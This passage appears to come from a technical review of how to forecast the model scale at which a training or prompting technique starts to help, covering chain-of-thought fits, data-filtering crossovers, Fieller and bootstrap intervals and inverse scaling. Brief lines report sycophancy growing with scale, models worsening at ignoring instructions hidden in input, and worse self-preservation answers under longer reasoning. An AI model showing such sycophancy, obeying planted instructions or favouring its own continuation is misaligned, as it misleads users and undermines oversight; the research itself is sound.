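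They split the models into fitting and testing sets at the training compute of Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, which took $8.4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. They used the 47 models at or below that level for fitting and the other 30 for testing. They also left out the scores of those 30 when calculating the components.

The techniques were two ways of prompting a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompting showed the model eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, while the baseline prompt gave examples without reasoning. Majority voting, which the researchers call self-consistency, sampled five chains of thought for each problem and took the most common answer. The researchers left GSM8K out of the tests that made up the scale, so the baseline score did not appear on both axes. They fitted separate curves to the baseline prompt, chain of thought,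 and chain of thought with voting.

All three curves predicted the held-out models well, and better than curves based on parameters or raw training compute did. With compute $C$ in units of $10^{21}$ FLOPs and $x = \log_{10}C$, the published fits are $1.09x - 4.77$ for the plain prompt, $2.04x - 5.53$ for chain of thought and $2.19x - 5.74$ with voting added, all in log-odds. They translate into these accuracies:

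| Llama-equivalent compute (FLOPs) | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.3\times10^{21}$ | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $8.4\times10^{22}$ (Llama 2 7B) | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| $1.6\times10^{23}$ (Llama 2 13B) | 8% | 26% | 28% |
| $8.4\times10^{23}$ (Llama 2 70B) | 17% | 61% | 66% |

Chain of thought scales much more steeply than voting. At the 70B model's compute, chain of thought adds 44 points to the plain prompt, and voting adds 5 more.

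The top row is the crossover. Setting the first two equations equal gives $x = 0.76/0.95 = 0.8$, or $6.3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, about a thirteenth of the compute used to train the smallest Llama 2 model. Both prompts solve only about 2% of the problems at that scale, and below it the fitted harm from chain of thought stays under half a percentage point, too small for any ordinary test to detect. A more useful figure for a developer is the scale at which the gain reaches, for example, five percentage points, which is about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs by the same equations.

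A second set of fits, on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, gives a crossover at $2.8\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. This estimate is less reliable because the slopes are closer together (1.26 and 1.62). Shifting either line by 0.1 in log-odds moves the GSM8K crossover by a factor of about 1.3 and the BIG-Bench Hard crossover by a factor of about 1.9.

Ruan and colleagues also converted the curves back into each family's own compute to see which families gained first. Most benefited similarly from chain of thought. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, and the DeepSeek-Coder models, trained on code, began to benefit at lower compute, but their gains then grew more slowly. This fits the regression weights, in which general knowledge and programming skill predicted the score far more strongly with chain of thought than without it. A crossover in FLOPs therefore depends on the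 pretraining data as much as on the technique.

### A cheaper version, and what the checks covered

Testing a technique on 47 models is more than many researchers can manage, so Ruan and colleagues worked out which models to drop. They used a criterion from the theory of experimental design called V-optimality. If $S$ holds the components of all the models and $S_M$ those of a chosen subset, the expected prediction error from fitting only the subset is proportional to

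$$\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(S^{\top}S\,(S_M^{\top}S_M)^{-1}\right).$$

The value is small when the subset spreads widely over the range of capabilities. The search covered every combination of whole model families that included Llama 2 and fit a budget of 8, 12 or 20 models. The eight-model list consists of the three Llama 2 models, Mixtral 8x7B, two Phi models and two MPT models. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as the full set. Random subsets did much worse, even with 16 or 20 models, so the choice of models matters more here than the number.

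The researchers published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. In September they reported results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate for the prompting techniques and for the tasks that others had called emergent, and they again beat forecasts from raw compute. They were least accurate for the plain prompt, which is the baseline, so errors there become errors in the estimated effect. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B are also far above the crossover, so their results can test only how large the gain has become.

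Chain of thought and voting are also capability techniques, chosen to get more sums right, and both work through the prompt and the sampling without changing the model. Ruan and colleagues say they have not tested fine-tuning and leave it to future work. They add that the method does not transfer directly to decisions about pretraining. Training with human feedback is a form of fine-tuning, so their results give no direct evidence that a curve fitted to weak models will predict the effect of this training on strong ones. A researcher could still use the short lists to find out, but would need a training run for each model.

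### When unfiltered data overtakes filtered data

Two studies of pretraining data apply the same approach to the question of how much of the web to discard, a choice developers make before any alignment work begins. Their filters are meant to make a model better in general, whereas the filters that Rathi and Radford tested were meant to make it worse at a chosen subject. The crossovers in these two studies therefore concern capability, not safety.

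Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with filtered versions of it. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models from 15 million parameters upwards for many different lengths of time, often repeating the data, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. On the smallest model, raw text gave a higher loss than four of the five filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. From 330 million parameters upwards, raw text gave a lower loss than all five, provided training went on long enough. They suggest that a large network can handle poor text in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to do this. They expect text with false statements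 to remain harmful at any model size, but found little of it in Common Crawl.

Their forecast asks how much compute it would take for the full archive, 240 trillion tokens, to beat RefinedWeb, a widely used filter that keeps 13% of the text. Training on the full archive was out of reach, so they fitted a curve to the crossovers themselves:

1. For each model size and each sample of the archive, they found the shortest training run on raw text that beat the best result the same model could reach on filtered text. A model of 1 billion parameters had to read the 670-million-token sample about once, a 2-billion-token sample about three times and a 10-billion-token sample about ten times.
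2. For each model size, they fitted a curve to these crossovers as the sample grew. Where a run had stopped too early to cross, they extrapolated its loss with a power law. The 80-million-parameter model never crossed on the largest sample.
3. They fixed a realistic training plan, either 600 tokens of training per parameter or four passes over the data, and read off the sample size at which each model would just break even under it.
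4. They fitted a power law between that sample size and the compute, and extended it to 240 trillion tokens.

The estimated crossover was near $10^{30}$ FLOPs for both training plans. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs for the largest training runs and a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. They say filtering remains important below the crossover.

The power laws fit with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but this is limited reassurance because each law is fitted to only a handful of points, one per model size, and those points come from the fitted curves in step 2, not directly from training runs. The agreement between the two plans is also weak evidence, since both start from the same crossovers. The main difficulty is that the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest sample had 10 billion tokens, and the archive is 24,000 times bigger. Duplicate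 pages also become more common as the sample grows, although Mohri and colleagues doubt that this changes the conclusion.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) treats filtering as a dial. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to questions from standard benchmarks, and a developer can keep as large a share of the top of the ranking as they like. The researchers tried keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and everything. For each dataset they trained 53 models, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and fitted

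$$\text{loss}(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $N$ the parameters and $D$ the training tokens. They fitted this to the loss on the benchmarks' correct answers. The loss on a model's own training text would not do, because an easy dataset gives a low loss whether or not it teaches much. A second curve turned the loss into accuracy. For MMLU, a broad exam, they had to score the text of each answer in place of its letter, because accuracy on the usual format followed the loss too erratically to fit.

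Each pair of neighbouring settings has its own crossover. Keeping 3% was best below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, keeping 10% was best around $10^{22}$, and keeping 30% was best beyond $10^{23}$. The researchers summarised the trend as

$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25},$$

where $F$ is the best percentage to keep, so the best share doubles with every sixteenfold increase in compute. The formula is only approximate. At $10^{23}$ FLOPs it gives 22%, while the best of the four tested settings was 30%. The models behind these curves also stopped at about $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, so the advantage of keeping 30% is a prediction that the researchers did not check by training. And the formula assumes that a developer increases model size and data together in the best proportion. When they kept the model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best share rose much more slowly.

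When extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about $4\times10^{25}$ FLOPs. Filtering would then stop helping at a scale below today's largest training runs, and about 25,000 times below the figure from Mohri and colleagues. The 2025 researchers warn that a power law may fail as the share approaches 100%. The two forecasts also concern different questions. In the 2025 study, keeping 100% means keeping all of a collection that NVIDIA had already cleaned and enriched with synthetic text, whereas for Mohri and colleagues it means keeping all the raw web pages. The 2025 study assumed an unlimited supply of text and measured accuracy on benchmarks, while Mohri and colleagues let the text run out and measured loss.

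## Calculating the crossover scale and its interval

Both forecasts about data filtering came from extending curves far past the measurements, so each needs an interval. When the curve is a straight line, short formulas give both the crossover scale and its interval.

### The crossover of a straight line

As in the previous section, let $a+bx$ be the line fitted to the effect, with $x$ the base-10 logarithm of scale, here counted in billions of parameters. It crosses zero at

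$$x^* = -\frac{a}{b}, \qquad N^* = 10^{x^*}.$$

If $b$ is positive, the technique starts to help at $N^*$. If $b$ is negative, it stops helping there.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher tests a technique on four models of one family and finds that it harms all of them, but harms the larger ones less:

| Size | $x$ | Effect in points | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
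| 1B | 0 | −6 | −5.8 | −0.2 |
| 3.2B | 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.1 | +0.6 |
| 10B | 1 | −3 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| 32B | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

The average of $x$ is 0.75 and the average effect is −3.25. Over the four models, the squared deviations of $x$ from its average add up to $S_{xx}=1.25$, and the products of those deviations with the effects add up to 4.25. The least-squares slope is therefore $4.25/1.25 = 3.4$ points per tenfold increase in size, and the intercept is $-3.25 - 3.4\times0.75 = -5.8$. The line crosses zero at $x^* = 5.8/3.4 = 1.71$, or about 51 billion parameters.

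This estimate depends most on the largest model's score. If the 32B model had scored one point better, the crossover would be 32 billion parameters, and one point worse would make it 100 billion. Changing the 3.2B model's score by one point would move the crossover only to 49 or 53 billion.

### Why the range is lopsided

The crossover is a ratio of two estimates, and the slope is in the denominator. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, so the formula can also be written as $x^* = 0.75 + 3.25/b$. Keeping that average fixed and changing only the slope gives these crossovers:

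| Slope | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 5.4 | 22B |
| 4.4 | 31B |
| 3.4 | 51B |
| 2.4 | 127B |
| 1.4 | 1,180B |

A slope estimate that is two points too steep moves the crossover by a factor of a little over 2, but one that is two points too shallow moves it by a factor of 23. As the slope approaches zero, the crossover goes to infinity. If the slope is negative, the line crosses zero on the other side of the data, at a very small model size.

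### The delta method

The usual shortcut is the delta method. It treats $x^*$ as if it responded in a straight line to small errors in $a$ and $b$, which gives the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(x^*) \approx \frac{V_a + 2x^*C_{ab} + x^{*2}V_b}{b^2},$$

where $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the variances of the two estimates and $C_{ab}$ is their covariance. All three come from the residuals. In the example, the squared residuals add up to 0.8. Dividing by the two degrees of freedom left after fitting a line to four points gives a residual variance of 0.4, from which $V_a=0.28$, $V_b=0.32$ and $C_{ab}=-0.24$. The standard error of $x^*$ is then 0.18.

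For a 95% interval, the forecaster multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's $t$ distribution, which is 4.30 for two degrees of freedom. The interval runs from $x=0.91$ to $x=2.50$, or from 8 to 315 billion parameters. Using the usual 1.96 instead would give 22 to 117 billion, which is far too narrow for four models.

Even with the right multiplier, the delta interval is in the wrong place. It includes 8 billion parameters, although the fitted effect there is −2.7 ± 1.4 points, which rules out a crossover. It also leaves out a trillion parameters, where the fitted effect is +4.4 ± 5.6 points and a crossover is still possible.

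### Fieller's method

The statistician Edgar Fieller avoided the division. For each candidate scale $x$, his method asks whether the effect there could be zero, given the noise. The range consists of every $x$ that passes:

$$(a+bx)^2 \le t^2\,(V_a + 2xC_{ab} + x^2V_b).$$

Solving this as a quadratic gives the two limits

$$x = \frac{-(ab-t^2C_{ab}) \pm \sqrt{(ab-t^2C_{ab})^2-(b^2-t^2V_b)(a^2-t^2V_a)}}{b^2-t^2V_b}.$$

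In the example, the limits are 1.19 and 4.23, or about 16 billion and 17 trillion parameters. The lower limit is a third of the best estimate, and the upper limit is more than 300 times the best estimate.

The result depends on the sign of $b^2-t^2V_b$, which is positive only when the slope is more than $t$ standard errors from zero. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, who mention the point where a regression line meets the axis as one use of the method, describe three possible outcomes. The example produces all three if its residuals grow while the fitted line stays the same:

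| Residuals | Fieller's 95% range for the crossover |
|---|---|
| As measured | 16 billion to 17 trillion |
| Doubled | Above 7.6 billion, or below 63 million |
| Tripled | Any scale |

With doubled residuals, the slope could be zero or negative, so the range has no upper limit. The piece below 63 million comes from lines that slope downward, which would mean the technique helps only tiny models. A forecaster with good independent reasons to believe that the effect rises with scale can ignore that piece, but the other piece still has no upper limit. Residuals 40% larger than the measured ones would already remove the upper limit.

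A range with no end accurately reflects what four noisy models can establish. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method whose ranges are always finite can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level allows. The delta method is one such method, and with doubled residuals it gives a range of 1.3 billion to 2 trillion.

In simulations from other fields, a large sample did not guarantee an accurate delta interval. *Ratios* (2007) found the delta and Fieller limits practically identical with 500 subjects. But in *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation*, a genetics study, the delta interval covered the true ratio too often or too rarely in most settings, even with 1,000 or 2,000 subjects, while Fieller's stayed near 95%. The delta method probably works when the denominator is many standard errors from zero. *A review of instrumental variable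 estimators for Mendelian randomization* similarly suggests Fieller's method when the relationship in the denominator is weak. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) recommends a bias-corrected delta interval because it is simple, but the paper's smallest simulated samples had 20 observations, whereas a crossover forecast usually has four or five.

### What bootstrapping adds

A bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling instead of using the formula. The forecaster repeatedly draws a set of models at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats, fits the line to each set, and records where it crosses zero. The middle 95% of the crossings is the interval. The method doesn't assume normally distributed errors, and it works for sigmoids and other curves that have no convenient formula for the variance.

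With four models, the bootstrap has only 256 equally likely draws, so it can be computed exactly for the example. Four of the draws repeat a single model and do not determine a line. The other 252 give a range of 16 billion to 10 trillion, close to the range from Fieller's method. But both bootstrap limits come from draws that contain only two different models, so neither is well supported.

With doubled residuals, the range becomes 27 million to 280 billion. The upper limit drops from 10 trillion even though the data are noisier, because the line through the 3.2B and 10B models now slopes downward. Bootstrap draws containing only those two models therefore give a line that crosses zero at a tiny scale, and they count towards the low end. Von Luxburg and Franz warn against bootstrapping a ratio directly because the resulting range can never be infinite.

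They discuss two safer versions. The first, proposed by Hwang in 1995, bootstraps the quantity that Fieller's method tests and uses the result in place of $t$. The second, their own, bootstraps separate intervals for the numerator and the denominator and divides one interval by the other. In their simulations with normal data, Fieller's method was slightly conservative, Hwang's gave slightly too little coverage, and theirs was more conservative than necessary. They recommend their own for data with extreme outliers. Either version can return an unbounded interval, but neither can make up for having only four models.

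### Three different thresholds

The scale where "the technique starts to help" can mean three things, and in the example they are far apart.

The first is the crossover itself, where the effect is zero. More testing makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the true value.

The second is the scale above which the effect is detectably positive. Statisticians have had a method for this since 1936, when Johnson and Neyman published a paper on educational problems. The Johnson–Neyman technique applies when the effect of one variable depends on another, and it finds the values of the second variable for which the effect of the first differs significantly from zero. Krause (2026), in *int3ract*, a software package for the method, starts from the regression

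$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1X + \beta_2M + \beta_3XM.$$

For a crossover, $Y$ is the score, $X$ is 1 with the technique and 0 without it, and $M$ is the logarithm of scale. The technique's effect at log scale $M$ is $\beta_1+\beta_3M$, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ are the $a$ and $b$ of the fitted line. The effect is significant wherever its absolute value exceeds the critical value times its standard error.

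That is the reverse of Fieller's inequality, so the two methods give the same limits. The technique does detectable harm below 16 billion parameters and gives detectable help above 17 trillion. In between, the data don't show whether it helps or harms. Krause uses the critical value for large samples, 1.96, which would put the upper boundary at 165 billion. If the residuals were doubled, the technique would not detectably help at any scale. Unlike the crossover, the threshold for detectable help depends on the experiment, and a researcher can lower it by testing more models.

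Waiting for a significant result can be the wrong rule for a developer who has to decide now. Krause also offers a Bayesian version, which gives the probability that the effect is positive at each scale. For the example, assuming no prior knowledge about the line, the probabilities are:

| Size | Fitted effect | 95% interval | Chance that the technique helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 | 1% |
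| 32B | −0.7 | −3.0 to 1.6 | 16% |
| 51B | 0.0 | −2.7 to 2.7 | 50% |
| 100B | 1.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | 84% |
| 1,000B | 4.4 | −1.2 to 10.0 | 96% |

A developer of a 1,000B model would probably be right to use the technique, although the effect at that scale isn't significant. All these figures depend on the assumption that the true relationship is a straight line, and intervals of this kind don't include the error from choosing the wrong curve.

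The third threshold is the scale where the technique's benefit equals its drawbacks. If the drawbacks are equivalent to $k$ points, the threshold is at $x = (k-a)/b$. In the example, a technique with drawbacks equivalent to 2 points reaches this threshold at about 197 billion parameters, nearly four times the crossover scale. Fieller's method applies again with $a-k$ in place of $a$, and gives an interval from 38 billion to 1.8 quadrillion parameters, which in practice has no upper limit. The drawbacks can be hard to express in the same unit as the benefit. Compute-equivalent units make this easy when the drawback is extra training, but a developer who gives up coding skill for honesty has to decide how much coding skill a given gain in honesty is worth.

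Krause also extends the Johnson–Neyman method to a second conditioning variable, which could be the amount of feedback data used in training. The crossover is then a curve, with a different scale for each amount of data. Estimating this curve requires four coefficients for the technique's effect instead of two, and therefore many more models.

### How many sizes and how many seeds

The range around a crossover depends mainly on how precisely the forecaster knows the slope. The 95% half-width of a fitted slope is

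$$\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \frac{R^2\,m(m+1)}{12(m-1)},$$

for $m$ sizes evenly spaced over $R$ factors of ten, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. Canale gives this formula for a related slope, the exponent with which burden grows, and finds half-widths of 0.87σ for five sizes over two factors of ten, 0.63σ for seven, and 0.52σ for eight over 2.2 factors of ten. Those figures are per unit of the natural logarithm. Multiplying them by 2.3 gives the half-width per tenfold increase in size, shown here with some smaller designs:

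| Sizes | Largest model ÷ smallest | Half-width of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 9.0σ |
| 4 | 32 | 3.8σ |
| 4 | 100 | 2.9σ |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0σ |
| 7 | 100 | 1.5σ |
| 8 | 160 | 1.2σ |

Three model sizes are almost useless because $t$ is 12.7 with one degree of freedom. Going to four or five helps a lot, and after that the gains shrink. The half-width is inversely proportional to the range $R$, so doubling $R$ halves it. Fieller's interval has an upper limit only if the half-width is smaller than the slope, which is useful to check before any training starts. With a slope of 3.4 and the design in the example, $\sigma$ has to stay below 0.88 points, and it was 0.63.

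If the researcher in the example can afford a fifth model, and the line and the residual standard deviation stay the same, a 100B model would narrow Fieller's range from 16 billion–17 trillion to 25–174 billion. A 0.3B model would narrow it to 20–316 billion for a tiny fraction of the price, but it relies more on the line staying straight, and a model that small may be at the floor. Putting all the models at the two ends of the range of scales would also make the slope estimate more precise, but would hide any bend in between.

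Training with more random seeds reduces $\sigma$ only up to a point. Part of the scatter comes from differences between the models themselves, such as a 10B model with an unusual architecture, and every seed at that size shares it. If this part has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, the combined $\sigma$ is 1.08 with one seed per size, 0.64 with four and 0.47 with sixteen, and it never falls below 0.4. Canale therefore recommends resampling over model sizes as well as over prompts and seeds.

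Canale also recommends choosing the number of seeds from a pilot estimate of $\sigma$, but a pilot with four sizes gives a poor estimate. In the example, the estimate is 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.0. Running several seeds at one size gives a better estimate of the seed noise but doesn't measure the differences between sizes.

Extra seeds help most at the smallest and largest model sizes, because those models influence the slope most. In Canale's pilot, adding two seeds at the largest size, 72B, changed the exponent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 0.89 to 0.83.

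### A published interval

Published intervals for a critical scale are rare. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), a May preprint, reports a critical scale of about 3.5 billion parameters for the Pythia models, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The Pythia family has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Amin's figure of 3.5 billion comes from two benchmark scores of untreated models, one on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, and one on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Between each pair of neighbouring sizes, Amin divided the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. The ratio was negative among the small models, which became less truthful as they got better at HellaSwag, and positive among the large ones, crossing zero at 3.5 billion. Amin calls the two sides "alignment tax" and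 "alignment bonus", but a developer can't use the figure to decide when to start using an alignment technique, because none was applied to these models.

Amin calculated the interval by refitting the zero crossing on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends about seven times as far above the estimate as below it, as expected for a ratio. The upper limit is larger than the biggest Pythia model, so it depends on extrapolation. Because Amin bootstrapped the crossing directly, the interval would have been finite however weak the evidence was.

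The interval covers only the Pythia family. Amin's estimates for other families run from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, a spread of about 60-fold, while the ends of the Pythia interval differ by less than fivefold. Two families trained on carefully selected data, Phi and Qwen3, show no negative stretch.

Amin, the sole author, says that OLMo, a model family from the research institute AI2, independently confirms the result. Between OLMo's 1B and 7B models, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points and the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%, which gives a ratio of zero. AI2 trained the models without knowing about the theory, but Amin did the analysis, on a single pair of models. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the formula that predicts where the ratio changes sign. No other group appears to have published a replication.

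## Why extrapolated curves go wrong

The intervals in the previous section account only for noise in the scores, on the assumption that the effect keeps following the fitted curve at untested sizes. In the four-model example, the largest model has 32 billion parameters and the estimated crossover is at 51 billion, so even that short forecast depends on the assumption.

### Distance from the fitted range

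Forecasts become less certain with distance even when the curve has the right shape. For a straight line through $m$ models, the standard error of the fitted effect at log scale $x$ is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average log scale of the models. Far from the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of factors of ten between $x$ and $\bar{x}$. In the example, the 95% interval for the effect is ±1.4 points in the middle of the data, at 5.6 billion parameters. By 10 trillion it has widened to ±8.0.

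Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the same problem for loss curves. If the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, an error of 0.02 in $\alpha$ changes the predicted gap by about 5% after a tenfold increase in compute and by about 20% after a 10,000-fold increase. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with synthetic runs and treat the limit as known. In practice a forecaster has to estimate the limit too, which adds error.

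In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted several loss curves, each to a separate sample of training runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimated limit varied widely from sample to sample. Their forecasts still worked at 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest model in the fit.

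They also found that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. About 8% of the settings they tried brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. With 4 settings per model size, they could see no scaling curve, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. This sensitivity could easily distort a crossover forecast. If a researcher tunes the baseline carefully and the new technique hardly at all, the technique will look worst on the smallest models. The fitted slope will then be too steep, and the forecast for large models too optimistic.

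### Several curves through the same points

A researcher rarely knows the right shape for an effect curve, and a few small models can't reveal it. The four effects in the example (−6, −3.5, −3 and −0.5 points) fit a straight line well, but they fit two other two-parameter curves almost as well. One levels off as models grow and the other speeds up. With $N$ in billions of parameters:

| Curve | Typical miss on the four models | Crossover | Effect at 1,000B |
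|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off: $1.73 - 7.78N^{-0.3}$ | 0.7 points | 150B | +0.8 |
| Straight line: $-5.8 + 3.4\log_{10}N$ | 0.6 points | 51B | +4.4 |
| Speeds up: $-8.23 + 2.76N^{0.3}$ | 0.7 points | 38B | +13.7 |

The differences in fit are far too small to choose between the curves, but the choice matters to a developer. If the technique's drawbacks are equivalent to 2 points, the line predicts that it will be well worth using at 1,000B, while the curve that levels off predicts that it won't be worth using at any size, because the benefit never rises above 1.73 points. Forecasts of burden are ambiguous in the same way, and a curve fitted to small models can understate later growth.

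Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing two placements of normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a language model in a manageable range. The original design put these layers after each block's main computation (post-norm), and later designs put them before it (pre-norm). They trained both versions at 4 and 34 million parameters, fitted loss curves, and tested the curves at 134 million. Pre-norm did better over the whole range. When they gave each design its own limit on the loss, the curves crossed beyond the tested sizes, with post-norm predicted to have the lower loss in larger models. When they assumed that both designs share one limit, pre-norm was predicted to keep the lower loss. Both assumptions predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the test could not show whether the crossover was real.

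They recommended pre-norm because it performed better in the range they had data for and because post-norm was harder to tune throughout. That seems sensible, but the field had settled on pre-norm years earlier, so this was not a blind test of their judgement.

The choice of curve can matter even with a great deal of data. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained about 1,000 models and compared two formulas for the loss. One, from the 2025 study of benchmark-matched data, assumes that extra text helps at the same rate for every model size, while the other lets that rate change with size. For models and datasets outside the fit, including a 25.1B model, the average error was 2.68% with the fixed rate and 0.50% with the changing one. A forecaster comparing two techniques needs the difference between two such predictions, and errors of 2.68% would hide the effect of a technique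 that changes the loss by 1%.

### Trends that reverse

A curve can also reverse direction. The best-known evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all third prizes because no task met the criteria for a higher one. The organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that entrants had not just found quirks of one model family.

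Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. One asks a model to copy a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. Another redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π equal to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new meaning. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- The model has learned a familiar text so well that it repeats it despite the instructions.
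- It imitates bad reasoning from its training data.
- The task contains an easier task that the model does instead (a distractor).
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

These results came from models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell with size on four tasks, but they fell and then recovered on six and rose throughout on one. Extra size alone can't explain the last result, because PaLM models within the contest's size range also improved on that task, while other model families got worse.

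They speculate that this happens because small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor and so score near chance, medium models can do the distractor, which lowers their score, and large models can ignore it. The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the 540B model did no better than the smallest one. The opposite reversal also occurred in the contest, where scores on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input first improved with size and then got worse.

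When the baseline trend reverses as models grow, the effect of any technique meant to fix the problem changes too. For instance, a technique that helps models ignore distractors would help most at middle sizes, and results from small models alone would show only the benefit increasing.

Wei and colleagues also measured a technique's effect directly. They gave PaLM models one worked example, with and without its reasoning written out. The reasoning helped models of 8B and above on almost every task, but the 1B model did worse with it on several. On the task with redefined symbols, only the 540B model gained, by about 6 points. The crossover for the same technique in the same model family was therefore below 8B on most tasks and above 62B on another.

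Researchers have kept finding tasks on which larger models do worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports 13 kinds of question on which this happened in at least three of four families of models that handle both images and text. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which models of up to 10B beat models of 70B or more, averaging 66.1% against 41.5%. The researchers picked those problems because small models did better on them, so luck probably accounts for part of the gap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models did worse on some questions about self-preservation as they reasoned for longer, so a trend can also reverse as something other than model size increases.

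### How often scores follow a simple trend

Contests and searches that look for odd scaling curves can't show how common such curves are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models at many scales, and plotted each task's score against the models' loss on ordinary text. On 18 tasks (39%), a straight line fitted closely after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Some of the sudden rises fit a sigmoid, so other methods might work on more than 39% of the tasks, though a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

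Small changes to the experiment altered the trends. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores went up and down with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. When researchers plotted scores on a question-answering test against loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on another collection called RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4. When they plotted the scores against loss on computer code, the order reversed. This is a direct problem for crossover forecasts, because which training data helped depended on how the researchers measured scale.

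Some odd trends come from wrong answers in the test. Lourie and colleagues left out one task because a widely used testing tool included wrong answers for it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a true-or-false test with its answers swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling, and they had people check a sample from every winning task.

All these figures describe raw scores. A technique's effect, which is the difference between scores with and without it, can be easier or harder to extrapolate than the scores themselves. Taking the difference cancels any quirk of a test that lowers both scores equally. But if the technique changes the model size at which scores rise sharply, the effect rises and then falls sharply, even though each score only rises.

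### Fitting a curve that bends

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, designed a formula for curves that change direction. It joins several power laws smoothly:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_if_i}.$$

Here $x$ is scale itself, not its logarithm, and $n$ is the number of breaks, the points where the curve bends. Break $i$ happens around scale $d_i$, $c_i$ sets how much the slope changes there, and $f_i$ sets how gradually it changes. With enough breaks, the formula can follow a curve that falls, rises and falls again. On a wide range of tasks, Caballero and colleagues report extrapolation errors averaging 0.86 times those of the best earlier formula, a modest improvement. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* lists AI alignment among the areas where the formula fits well.

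Fitting the formula requires data from many model sizes. With one break, it has six parameters, more than the number of sizes in most open model families. Laboratories that can train dozens of models have a better chance of fitting it.

More data doesn't solve the problem of a break that lies beyond the largest model. Suppose a break has $c = 0.5$ and the largest model is one tenth of the scale at which it happens. If the break is gradual ($f = 1$), the curve at that model is already about 5% below its original power law, which a careful researcher with many seeds might notice. If the break is sharp ($f = 0.2$), the difference is about one part in a million. No experiment would detect that, and the fit would be excellent until the forecast failed. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from a single best-fitting curve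 are inherently uncertain, even when the curve is a broken law.

A forecaster may still have reasons from outside the data to expect a break in the curve. For example, if small models all score near chance on a test that larger models can pass, the curve of scores has to bend somewhere.

### Leaving out the largest models

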